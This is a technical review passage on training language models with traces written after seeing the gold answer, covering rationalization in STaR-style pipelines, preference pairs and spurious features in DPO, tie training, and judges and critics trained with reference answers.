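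That may be right, but the result is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because these students had trained on mathematics traces. Their scores show that a habit learned from mathematics didn't spoil multiple-choice answers, but not how training on conditioned multiple-choice traces would affect a student. The tests may also have elicited little reasoning, since Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond before training, barely above the 40.9% that Lin and colleagues reached with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

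There is some evidence that models also rationalize on multiple-choice questions. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes a test with 44 four-option science questions in which the researchers replaced the gold answer in the teacher's prompt with a different one. The teacher gave the replacement answer 59.1% of the time.

### Showing the answer only after a failure

Most pipelines that follow STaR show the model the answer only for problems it has failed. The 935 matched problems exclude these by design, so Lee and colleagues built a second kind of dataset. It combines the correct blind traces with conditioned traces for the problems that blind sampling failed to solve.

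| Model | Share of conditioned traces | Blind traces only | With recovered problems | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 95.2% | 91.2% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.6% | 92.2% | 90.7% | 1.5 |

If the harm were proportional to the share of conditioned traces, scores would drop by about 7.4 and 2.0 points. The actual drops are smaller, plausibly because the recovered problems also teach the student something new. Both students would still have done better without those problems. The evidence is weak for the second model, where the 1.5-point drop is an average of two runs.

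Zelikman and colleagues found the opposite effect on CommonsenseQA, where adding questions the model solved only after seeing the answer gave better results than training on blind traces alone. They used a different model and task from Lee and colleagues, which may explain the difference. GPT-J could barely reason, so it had a lot to gain from more worked examples and no good reasoning for them to damage, whereas Qwen3-8B already solved 95% of MATH-500. CommonsenseQA also asks for a choice among five options with a sentence or two of support, so a trace that gives the answer early skips little reasoning. This explanation is an inference, because neither experiment varied the model's ability while holding the task fixed.

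The choice of baseline can also make a hint look better than it is. Training on conditioned traces alone raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 79.6% to 82.4% on MATH-500, while training on blind traces for the same problems raised it to 89.7%. A developer who compared the model only with its score before training would conclude that the hints had worked.

*HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest contrary result for current models. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, made 30 attempts at each of 919 competition problems without seeing the answer. For problems where fewer than half the attempts succeeded, it made 30 more with the answer in its prompt. For problems where at most one succeeded, the pipeline also cut failed attempts back to just before an early jump in the teacher's uncertainty and had the teacher continue from there with the answer as a hint. A filter then removed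 the most suspicious fifth of the hinted traces, judged by whether they contained a surprising step after which the answer suddenly became almost certain.

Conditioned traces made up 39% of the final dataset. Students trained in three stages, starting with the blind traces. These are the average scores of one student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on five benchmarks:

| Training data | Average accuracy |
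|---|---|
| None (the original student) | 40.6% |
| Blind traces, 30 attempts per problem | 49.3% |
| Blind traces, with HEAL's sampling budget | 51.1% |
| HEAL without repaired attempts | 54.4% |
| HEAL without the filter | 54.2% |
| HEAL | 58.9% |

Hinted traces can clearly be useful. Even without the filter, the student trained on them beat the one trained on blind traces with the same amount of sampling compute, although HEAL's staged training accounts for some of that lead. Another staged method, which used no hints, averaged 51.7%.

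Several differences may explain why hints helped here and not for Lee and colleagues. HEAL's students were far from their ceiling and learned from a larger teacher, so they had more to gain from hard problems. The filter also removes the kind of step that did most of the damage in Lee and colleagues' traces, a result stated before anything supports it. And Zhang and colleagues compared hinted traces with having fewer hard problems, not with blind traces for the same problems. Their gain is therefore compatible with hints making each trace less useful, as long as the extra problems helped more than the hints hurt.

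Another way to use the reference on failed problems is to show it only to a separate tutor model. In Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, the tutor reads each of the writer's attempts. When an attempt fails, the tutor cuts it back to the last useful paragraph and inserts a hint in the writer's own style. The writer continues from there without seeing the solution. The first hint only names the next goal. If the writer remains stuck, later hints become more specific, and the most specific one carries out the single step the writer is missing.

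A 4-billion-parameter student trained on these traces scored 64.4% on three years of AIME problems, compared with 60.6% after training on the writer's unedited traces and 59.9% after training on only the correct ones. On olympiad proofs graded out of 7, it averaged 1.15, compared with 0.97 after training on the unedited traces. The student trained on 2,009 of these traces, 2,500 unedited traces or 768 correct ones, so the comparison with the correct traces in particular does not separate the effect of the hints from the effect of having more problems.

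The hints remain in the text that the student imitates, so it does learn from ideas whose source it can't see. Mahdavi and colleagues found that the student began writing itself similar hints at difficult points, and then considered a wider range of next steps. A student can learn to produce an inserted goal or question on its own, but it can't learn to produce the final answer before doing the work.

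## Building preference pairs when one side saw the answer

Preference training needs a chosen and a rejected response for each problem, and the gold answer makes the chosen one easy to get. For the problem about Julia's spoons, the rejected response could be an ordinary failed attempt that computes 12 − 5 − 3 = 4. The chosen response could be the one that opens with 10 spoons, which a model wrote after seeing the answer. The preference label is correct, and the developer hopes the student will learn to add back the three used spoons. But the two responses also differ in how soon they state an answer, and DPO can reward any feature that distinguishes chosen from rejected text.

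### What separates chosen from rejected

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What separates them besides quality |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind and correct | Answer-blind and wrong | Features that happen to accompany correct answers, such as length |
| Answer-conditioned | Answer-blind | Anything that seeing the answer changes, such as early answers and fewer expressions of doubt |
| From a person or a reference dataset | The student's own | Anything that marks the author, such as vocabulary, format and length |
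| Answer-conditioned | Answer-conditioned | Little, if both prompts gave the same answer and instructions |

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) mostly paired solutions that the model wrote without seeing the reference answer. Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with wrong ones to make up to ten pairs per problem. The model trained on these pairs wrote the solutions for the next round. After four rounds, its accuracy had risen from 55.6% to 81.6%.

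Their loss adds a supervised term that makes the chosen response more likely. One round with this term reached 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so the loss can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. In their GSM8K runs, ordinary DPO did lower the probability of the chosen responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone made the rejected responses more likely too, and reached only 65.2%.

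The GSM8K pairs weren't purely answer-blind, however, because Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solution to each problem's correct solutions so that every problem had at least one. If the model never solved a problem, the human solution was the chosen response in all of that problem's pairs, so the pairs for the hardest problems compared a human's solution with the model's attempts. ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, has no written solutions, so they dropped the questions that the model never answered correctly. Accuracy on ARC still rose from 77.8% to 86.7%, even though some chosen traces must have reached the right answer by luck, since a random guess is right about a quarter of the time.

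SPIN labels each response as chosen or rejected based only on who wrote it. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) took each response in a fine-tuning dataset as the chosen one and had the current model write the rejected one, without anyone judging which was better. Training rewards the model for telling the two sources apart. They proved that training reaches its optimum only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the dataset's. SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a public leaderboard from 58.14 to 63.16.

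One example asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's response says it has no current data and names buses as the historical favourite. The model's response gives precise figures, with 55% of commuters using cars. The label would be the same whichever claim was true. This is reasonable if the developer wants the student to match the dataset in every respect, including its caution. But if the people who wrote the dataset's solutions had the answers in front of them, the student also learns to imitate writing that relies on already having the answer.

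Conditioning both responses on the gold answer removes the difference between their prompts. But nearly all the responses then end in the gold answer, so the developer has to rank them by something other than correctness. Conditioning the rejected response on a wrong answer instead may produce a poor contrast. When Ikram and colleagues asked a model for reasoning that ends in the wrong answer "4 spoons", it solved the problem correctly and then added an absurd last step. A pair containing that response would mostly teach a student to avoid absurd endings rather than its own mistakes. If the loss includes a supervised term like the one above, the student also still imitates answer-conditioned text.

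### How much weight an early answer can gain

A small calculation shows how the prompt can leak into the label. It is an illustration, not an experiment. Suppose a reward model can see only whether a trace states its answer early, and gives such traces an extra reward of $w$. If both traces in a pair do so, or neither does, their rewards are equal and the pair has no effect on $w$. The remaining pairs determine it. If chosen traces state the answer early with probability $p$ and rejected ones with probability $q$, independently, the Bradley-Terry model fits best at

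$$w=\ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

The table uses the answer-first rates that Lee and colleagues measured, 47.4% for conditioned traces and 26.6% for blind ones. All the rejected traces are blind. The middle row sets the share of conditioned traces at 45.8%, matching the dataset that Lee and colleagues built by showing Qwen3-8B the answer only after it failed.

| Chosen traces | Early answer only in the chosen trace | Early answer only in the rejected trace | Weight $w$ |
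|---|---|---|---|
| All conditioned | 34.8% of pairs | 14.0% of pairs | ln 2.49 ≈ 0.91 |
| 45.8% conditioned | 26.5% | 17.0% | 0.45 |
| All blind | 19.5% | 19.5% | 0 |

A weight of 0.91 means that when two traces differ only in this respect, the reward model gives the one with the early answer a 71% probability of winning. The weight will be there even if every label in the dataset is correct.

DPO can then exaggerate the habit. The best policy under its objective multiplies the odds of an early answer by $e^{w/\beta}$, so a smaller drift penalty $\beta$ makes the habit stronger. Suppose the student starts at the blind rate of 26.6%. With $\beta=1$ it would end at 47.4%, the same rate as the chosen traces. With $\beta=0.5$ it would end at 69%, and with $\beta=0.1$, the value that Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K, at over 99.9%. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and a real model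 has other features to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to match the rate in the data.

The independence assumption probably makes the weight too low. Some problems are likely to produce early answers from both prompts, so fewer pairs differ, but those that do are more lopsided. If both traces answered early in 18% of pairs, instead of the 12.6% that independence implies, the weight would be 1.23.

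Another assumption, that rejected traces answer early 26.6% of the time, works in the opposite direction. That rate comes from correct blind traces, but rejected traces are usually wrong. If wrong traces answered early 47.4% of the time, the weight would be zero, and at higher rates the pairs would discourage early answers. Likewise, when both sides are blind, the weight is zero only if early answers are equally common in right and wrong traces. Developers should therefore measure the rates on the actual chosen and rejected responses.

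### ExPO's case for conditioned explanations

The best evidence in favour of conditioned chosen responses comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*. They focused on problems the student rarely or never solves, for which blind sampling can't supply a correct response. In the DPO version of their method, the student writes the chosen response from the problem and the gold answer, and the rejected response from the problem alone. The student writes all the responses before training in the offline version, while in the online version the updated student keeps replacing them with new ones.

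They compared this with using expert-written solutions as the chosen responses. The table gives accuracy with four attempts per problem on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Student and version | MATH, own explanations | MATH, expert solutions | GSM8K, own explanations | GSM8K, expert solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, offline | 45.7% | 38.7% | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, online | 50.2% | 53.6% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
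| Qwen2.5-3B, offline | 54.3% | 43.7% | 80.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, online | 60.4% | 49.3% | 85.4% | 76.3% |

The student's own explanations did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 7 to 11 points. The exception is the online Llama student on MATH.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how likely the student is to write each kind of text from its normal prompt. They found that the student assigns a much higher probability to its own explanations than to expert solutions, which makes sense because the prompt used to generate the explanations adds only the few tokens that give the answer. They also approximate how much a single training update improves the student's expected accuracy. The main term is proportional to the probability that the student would write the response from its normal prompt, so training on text it would almost never write should improve its accuracy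 little.

They also observed that training on expert solutions produced a deceptively low loss. The DPO loss depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. Suppose an expert solution starts with a probability of $e^{-300}$ and training raises it to $e^{-250}$, while the rejected response's probability stays the same. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.007, which looks like successful training, but the student will still never write the solution.

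This observation is more convincing than the approximation. If each token of a 200-token response has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about $4\times10^{-20}$, so the term that the approximation treats as the main one is tiny for any full solution. Most of what the student learns must come from the update's effect on similar responses, which the approximation neglects by assuming that updates for different responses are almost unrelated.

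ExPO's reinforcement-learning version also trains on the conditioned explanation, by adding a small supervised term to GRPO. This helps most on problems where GRPO has nothing to learn from. On the hardest of the five MATH levels, Qwen2.5-3B solved 23% of problems within four attempts, compared with 12% when the extra term used expert solutions and 2% with GRPO alone. The original model solved only 9% of these problems in 128 attempts, so training did more than make existing solutions more frequent.

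The benefit was smaller for the largest models. On the full MATH test set, the explanations raised accuracy over plain GRPO by 18.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (from 50.3% to 68.7%) but by only 5.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model (from 78.1% to 83.2%). The larger model had less room to improve and was trained with a method that updates fewer parameters. Still, the pattern is consistent with the earlier contrast between GPT-J, which gained from rationalization, and Qwen3-8B, which lost accuracy.

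### Is conditioned text close to the student's own?

Zhou and colleagues describe conditioned explanations as in-distribution, while Lee and colleagues call conditioned traces off-policy. They disagree less than it seems, because they use different comparisons. In ExPO, Zhou and colleagues show that conditioned text is closer than expert text to the student's own writing. Lee and colleagues show that conditioned text still differs from what the student writes without seeing the answer, and that this difference can be harmful.

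ExPO's DPO results therefore support using the student's explanations instead of an expert's solutions. They don't show that these explanations are better than correct responses the student wrote without seeing the answer, because the comparison didn't include any.

A direct test would use problems that the student sometimes solves. Both arms would have the same rejected responses and only correct chosen responses, but the writer of the chosen responses would see the answer in one arm and not in the other. Until developers run this test on their own student, they can only infer that conditioned preference pairs harm it, based on results from supervised training and the theory of spurious features.

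*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* suggests that the penalty seen in supervised fine-tuning may not carry over unchanged to preference training. It compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a related preference method on synthetic tasks, with misleading features at rates of 10% and 90%. The preference methods were relatively robust on mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depend heavily on context. However, the misleading features did not come from showing a writer the answer.

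One of ExPO's own examples also shows that a conditioned explanation can have flaws that the label hides. A box holds six cards, three black on both sides, two red on both sides, and one with a side of each colour. The task is to find the probability that the other side of a randomly drawn card is red, given that the visible side is red. Five sides are red, and four of them belong to the all-red cards, so the answer is 4/5. The student's blind attempt gave 1. Its conditioned explanation gave 4/5, but it also claimed that the box has 6 sides in total, when six cards have 12, and used that to calculate a useless probability of 5/6. The paper presents the explanation's steps as correct. In a preference pair, this explanation is the chosen response, so DPO makes its false statements more likely along with the rest.

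### The prompt as a confounder

A confounder is a factor that influences both the things under comparison and the outcome. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies confounders in human preference data. In one dataset, people wrote prompts and judged responses under instructions to focus on either helpfulness or harmlessness, so the instructions influenced both the prompts and the labels. In another, taken from Reddit, each community has its own writing style and its own idea of a good answer.

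The proposed remedy is backdoor adjustment. For each pair, the method adds each possible value of the confounder to the prompt in turn, computes the DPO loss, and averages the losses, weighted by how common each value is overall. This works only if the developer recorded the confounder. It also multiplies training compute by 2 for the two sets of instructions and by up to 18 for the 18 Reddit communities, although sampling a few values at a time reduces this.

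Le and colleagues don't study answer visibility, and their adjustment wouldn't fix a dataset in which the response written with the answer always wins. The confounder here is which response was written with the answer, and it fully determines the winner. It is the first response as often as the second, so averaging over the two cases gives every pair a preference of one half. The adjustment would therefore remove the whole signal, including the part about quality. Recording which response was written with the answer is useful only if responses written without it sometimes win.

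Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain why collecting more pairs doesn't help either. They describe each response by two sets of features, those that determine its quality and spurious ones that don't. If the policy is log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt, DPO becomes logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses. Let $\Delta\phi$ be this difference, $\mu$ its average and $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$. When the weights stay small, the change in them that minimizes the loss is approximately

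$$\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. It may be more common in chosen responses, as early answers are. In the worked example, the average difference is 0.474 − 0.266 = 0.208, and the two traces differ in 48.8% of pairs, so the formula gives $\beta\tilde\theta = 2\times0.208/0.488\approx0.85$, close to the exact 0.91. A feature that is equally common on both sides can also gain weight if it correlates with differences in quality, because the regression attributes part of the effect of quality to the feature.

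Neither cause depends on the number of pairs. More data makes the estimate of $\tilde\theta$ more precise, but the estimate still converges to a nonzero spurious weight. This weight does no harm while the correlation holds, but for answer-conditioned pairs the correlation breaks as soon as the student has no answer to copy.

Moya and colleagues tested the theory by training a language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and building age correlated with quality in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92.3% of the time when the correlation held, 74.0% when it was absent, and 64.2% when it was reversed.

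### Producing both sides under the same prompt

The simplest remedy is to sample both responses from the student under its normal prompt and sort them by correctness. Right and wrong attempts will still differ, but not because of the prompt. If the student never solves a problem, the developer can sample more, drop the problem, or use the answer-conditioned trace for supervised training instead of in preference pairs. The previous section's evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of such traces applies to that last option.

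A developer who already has mixed pairs can balance them on a feature they can measure. In the worked example with all chosen traces conditioned, only the chosen trace has the early answer in 34.8% of pairs, and only the rejected trace has it in 14.0%. Dropping 20.8% of the pairs, all from the larger group, makes the two groups equal and brings the weight to zero. But balancing this feature doesn't remove the other differences in conditioned traces, such as their length, their expressions of doubt and, for code, how much of the reference program they repeat.

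### Adding ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. A coin flip decides which response counts as chosen, and the DPO loss stays the same.

The reason it works takes only a few lines. Let $d$ be the difference between the two responses' spurious features, and let $m$ be the difference between their implicit rewards, which is $\beta$ times the difference in how much each has gained in log-probability since training began. Averaging the DPO loss over both possible labels gives

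$$\ell=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],\qquad \nabla\ell=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\big(\tfrac m2\big)\,d$$

The loss is smallest at $m=0$, where the model gives both responses the same reward. The two responses don't differ in quality, so the gradient contains only $d$, and the tie directly changes only the spurious weights. The tie has no effect once the model is indifferent, so it won't turn an unwanted preference into an aversion.

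Ties reduce the spurious weight but don't eliminate it, because the ordinary pairs still push it up. In the worked example, suppose each tie contains one trace with an early answer and one without. The weight falls from 0.91 to 0.52 if ties make up a quarter of the training pairs, and to 0.28 if they make up half.

In the hotel test, adding ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64.2% to 86.7%, while accuracy under the original correlation stayed at about 92%. In a separate simulation with a small neural network, where ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy under a reversed correlation rose from about 25% to 70%. These are large gains, but the researchers designed both tasks so that they could separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

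The choice of ties matters too. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then keeps the ties where that model most strongly prefers one response. By the formula above, these ties have the largest gradients for a given $d$. With 500 ties on a version of the hotel task, this rule scored 92.1% when the correlation was reversed, versus 74.6% for random ties. In a second task, the safe response was always the right choice, and in the training data it usually contained more emojis. When the emoji pattern was reversed, the rule scored 68.4% and random selection 59.3%.

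Some developers already collect ties but discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that the Llama 3 pipeline discarded pairs of similar responses, and that the Qwen2 pipeline kept only the most and least preferred of several responses. The paper proposes using such pairs instead, by replacing the Bradley-Terry model with one that assigns a probability to a tie.

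For answer-conditioned data, a developer could make ties by copying a correct trace and moving its first statement of the answer to the end. Lee and colleagues made a similar edit by deleting that statement from supervised training data, but they didn't use the results as ties. The original and edited traces contain the same derivation, so random labels would teach the student that the answer's position doesn't matter. If the developer thinks an unsupported early answer makes a trace worse, labeling the edited version as chosen would be more consistent. But too many such pairs could teach the student to delay stating even an answer it has already derived.

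Building reliable ties from natural text remains an open problem, because someone has to judge that the two responses are equally good. Tie training can't take a model beyond the measure of quality used to declare the ties, a limitation discussed in the comments under the forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. If the only measure is whether the final answer matches, a sound derivation and an unsupported shortcut count as a tie, and training on them would make the student indifferent between the two.

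## Training judges and critics with the answer in view

Distinguishing a sound derivation from an unsupported shortcut requires a model that can evaluate reasoning, and developers often show such models the reference answer during training. A judge may receive the correct verdict, a critic the reference solution, and a value function the answer itself. Judges and critics often have to work without the answer later, so training them on text written with access to it can cause the same problems as it does for a solver. A value function differs because it produces only numbers and isn't needed after training.

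### Justifying a known verdict

Mahan and colleagues compared several ways of turning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into a judge that picks the better of two responses. They trained it on UltraFeedback, about 61,000 comparisons of general assistant responses, and tested it on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
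|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasons before its verdict | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Trained to give the verdict without reasoning | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Fine-tuned on its own blind reasoning, correct verdicts only | 67.4% | About the same as untrained |
| DPO on its own blind reasoning, correct against incorrect verdicts | 73.9% | 81.9% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning written with the verdict shown | About the same as DPO | Below untrained |

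The judge in the last row matched the best methods on familiar data, but on RewardBench it did worse than a model with no judge training. It also fell below the untrained model on RewardBench when the researchers trained it on UltraInteract, a set of comparisons in mathematics, code and logic. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, it matched the DPO judge's 90.2%, while judges that wrote no reasoning scored a little higher, at about 94%.

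Fine-tuning on blind reasoning barely changed the judge, perhaps because a correctness filter is weak when there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose a judge can tell which response is better for 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It is right 80% of the time, so a quarter of the traces that pass the filter justify a lucky guess. Showing the verdict also keeps the pairs that the filter would discard, which may explain the better score on familiar data.

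Mahan and colleagues suspect that the judge failed on RewardBench because the rationalized traces were off-policy, so it could learn to reproduce such reasoning on pairs like those in training but wrote something different on new pairs. A related experiment partly supports this explanation. They fine-tuned the same model on GPT-4 traces that reached the correct verdict, and it scored only 70.5% on RewardBench. When GPT-4 supplied just the first round of traces and the model wrote the later rounds itself, its score rose from 69.6% to 78.3%. Traces from another model can therefore do similar harm even when that model was not shown the correct verdict.

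However, the same procedure made the judge worse when the first round of traces came from Llama-3.1-70B. Its RewardBench score fell from 77.1% after that round to 63.4% after two more rounds of training on its own traces, so on-policy text evidently isn't enough. The experiments also lack a control in which the writer of the rationalized traces doesn't see the verdict, so they can't separate the effect of seeing the verdict from the effect of learning from unfamiliar text.

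### What hints contributed to DeepSeek-GRM

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined hinted and blind traces and measured what each kind added. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, first writes principles for evaluating the responses to a prompt, then critiques the responses and scores each from 1 to 10.

The training text came from an existing model, which evaluated each set of responses three times without being told which response was preferred. The pipeline removed evaluations that disagreed with the preference label. It also removed sets that the model got right all three times, because they were too easy. The pipeline could then add the position of the preferred response to the prompt as a hint and sample one more evaluation, which it kept if the scores agreed with the hint.

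Some of the hinted critiques contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, so Liu and colleagues added online reinforcement learning, in which the judge evaluates responses without a hint. The judge receives a reward of 1 if it scores the preferred response highest and −1 otherwise. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks.

| Judge's fine-tuning data | Before reinforcement learning | After |
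|---|---|---|
| No evaluations, only general instructions | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Hinted evaluations | 67.4 | Not reported |
| Blind evaluations | 68.0 | Not reported |
| Both | 68.8 | 69.9 |

On balance, the hinted evaluations helped, raising the score by 1.3 points on their own and by 0.8 when added to the blind ones. Blind evaluations raised it more, by 1.9 points on their own and by 1.4 when added to the hinted ones. Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the shortcuts.

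One benchmark, PPE Correctness, doesn't fit that explanation. It tests whether a judge can pick out correct responses to questions with checkable answers, so shortcuts should do the most damage there. But removing the hinted evaluations lowered the score by 1.4 points, compared with 1.0 for removing the blind ones. Perhaps the hints recovered hard reasoning problems that were worth having despite the poor critiques. The differences are small enough that they could also be noise.

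Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning on evaluations reached 68.7, almost the same score as fine-tuning on both kinds. A developer who can run online training may therefore need few or no hinted critiques.

A judge that can see the reference answer mostly has to compare answers with it, while a judge that can't has to work out which response is right. Adding the reference to DeepSeek-GRM-27B's prompt raised its accuracy on PPE Correctness from 59.8% to 91.6%, and on the programming part from 50.1%, which is no better than guessing, to 86.6%. A judge trained on judgments written with the reference in view may learn to declare answers wrong without being able to check them.

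JudgeLM, a family of judge models from 2023, was trained with the reference randomly removed from some examples, so that one model learns to judge with and without it. For this to work as intended, the judgments in the reference-free examples must also come from a writer that didn't see the reference. If the pipeline deletes the reference from the prompt but keeps a judgment that relied on it, the student sees less than the writer did, which is the same mismatch as in STaR.

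### Using gold judgments to grade the reasoning

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, show the gold judgment to a grader instead of training the judge to imitate it. They are concerned with verdicts that are right for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and one response comforts the user while the other gives a clinical account of anxiety. The judge correctly prefers the comforting response, but its stated reason is that the response uses a bulleted list.

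For each comparison, a gold judgment explains why the preferred response is better. A grader model extracts the decisive reasons from it and checks whether the judge's reasoning identifies them. Lai and colleagues then compute how often a correct verdict has the wrong reasons behind it:

$$\text{spurious correctness}=\frac{\text{correct verdicts whose reasoning doesn't match}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}$$

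Multiplying label accuracy by one minus this rate gives what they call the fidelity score, the share of all comparisons where both the verdict and the reasoning are right.

Two judges with similar label accuracy can differ widely in fidelity. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, RRM-32B picked the right response 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's, so their fidelity scores were 30.6% and 44.5%. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside benchmarks the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse and the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved.

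R-Align trains a judge by reinforcement learning and rewards it only if the verdict is correct and the grader accepts the reasoning. The comparison judge needed only a correct verdict to earn the reward. The last column gives the average score over eight benchmarks for a policy trained with each judge. The policy scored 53.9 before this training.

| Judge | Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 | Share that are spurious | Policy's average score |
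|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasoning | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the 14-billion-parameter judge's reasoning worse but made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter judge's reasoning on the same benchmark. Switching from hinted fine-tuning to online reinforcement learning, as Liu and colleagues did, therefore removes text written to reach a known verdict but doesn't ensure that the judge's reasons are sound.

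Across seven judges, the policy's final score correlated at 0.95 with the judge's fidelity score on HelpSteer3 and at 0.37 with its label accuracy. The sample is small, and six of the judges are versions of two models. The gains were also uneven. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained under R-Align scored 64.2 on AIME 2025, compared with 58.3 for the policy whose judge had learned from verdicts alone. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the R-Align policy scored lower, at 26.9 compared with 30.3.

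The gold judgments are a weak point. For HelpSteer3, Google's Gemini-3-Pro combined comments from several human annotators. Most of the other training data had only labels, so Gemini-3-Pro received the label and wrote an explanation for it. Its prompt included an instruction to justify the label by minor factors, such as tone or formatting, if there was no material difference between the responses. A reason as poor as the bulleted list could therefore become the gold reason, and the judge would be rewarded for agreeing with it.

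Lai and colleagues compared the grader with human annotators on 53 cases and found close agreement (F1 of 0.90). But the annotators were also comparing the judge's reasoning with the gold judgment, so the check doesn't establish that the gold judgments are sound. Showing the label to whoever writes the gold judgment does less harm here than in supervised fine-tuning, because the judge writes its own text and doesn't have to reproduce the gold judgment. The reward can still steer the judge towards reasons made up to fit a label.

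### Showing a critic the reference solution

A critic has to find what went wrong in an attempt, which is much easier with a correct solution to compare against. For the failed attempt at Julia's problem, 12 − 5 − 3 = 4, a critic that can see the reference only has to find where the two calculations differ.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, use reference solutions to train a verifier, a critic whose feedback ends in a verdict of true or false. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives a problem, the reference solution and an attempt, and analyses the attempt step by step. The pipeline keeps the critiques whose verdicts are correct and fine-tunes the verifier on them with the reference removed. It then trains the verifier with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts. Mahan and colleagues note that *Generative Verifiers* (2024), another method for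 training verifiers on mathematics, also relies on full reference solutions during training.

At test time, the verifier helps choose among 16 solutions to the same problem. It critiques each solution 16 times, and solutions it accepts more often get more weight in a vote on the final answer. With solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an ordinary majority vote was right on 55.7% of problems. The weighted vote was right on 55.5% after the verifier was fine-tuned on the training critiques, and on 58.2% after reinforcement learning. With solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, the three figures were 61.8%, 62.2% and 63.0%.

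A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct critique. Yang and colleagues drew samples of 30 critiques that had passed the filter, and human reviewers judged only 77% to 80% of them accurate. The paper's example critique has such a flaw. The problem is to find how many games 16 teams must play so that among any three teams, at least two have met. The critique's calculation, 120 − 64 = 56, is right, and so is its rejection of the attempted answer, 65. But it misdescribes the task as avoiding three mutually unconnected teams in the complement graph, where edges join teams that haven't played, when the condition rules out three mutually connected teams in that graph.

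For programming, test results can take the place of a reference solution. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a critic the error message and details of the failing test, then removed this information and fine-tuned the critic on the critiques it had written. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the solver's revised program passed all the tests. The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The last two columns give the share of all programs that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong during revision.

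| Feedback to the solver | Solved | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Untrained critic that sees the test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0% |
| Critic fine-tuned on critiques written with test results | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| The same critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The critic never broke a working program when it could see the test results. After fine-tuning on critiques written this way, a critic without the results repaired more programs than the untrained one and got better at telling working programs from broken ones, with its F1 score rising from 61.2 to 68.6. But it also broke so many working programs that the total didn't improve. This is probably because a critic that sees a failing test has no reason to doubt that there is a bug, so its critiques contain little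 of the caution that a critic without the test needs.

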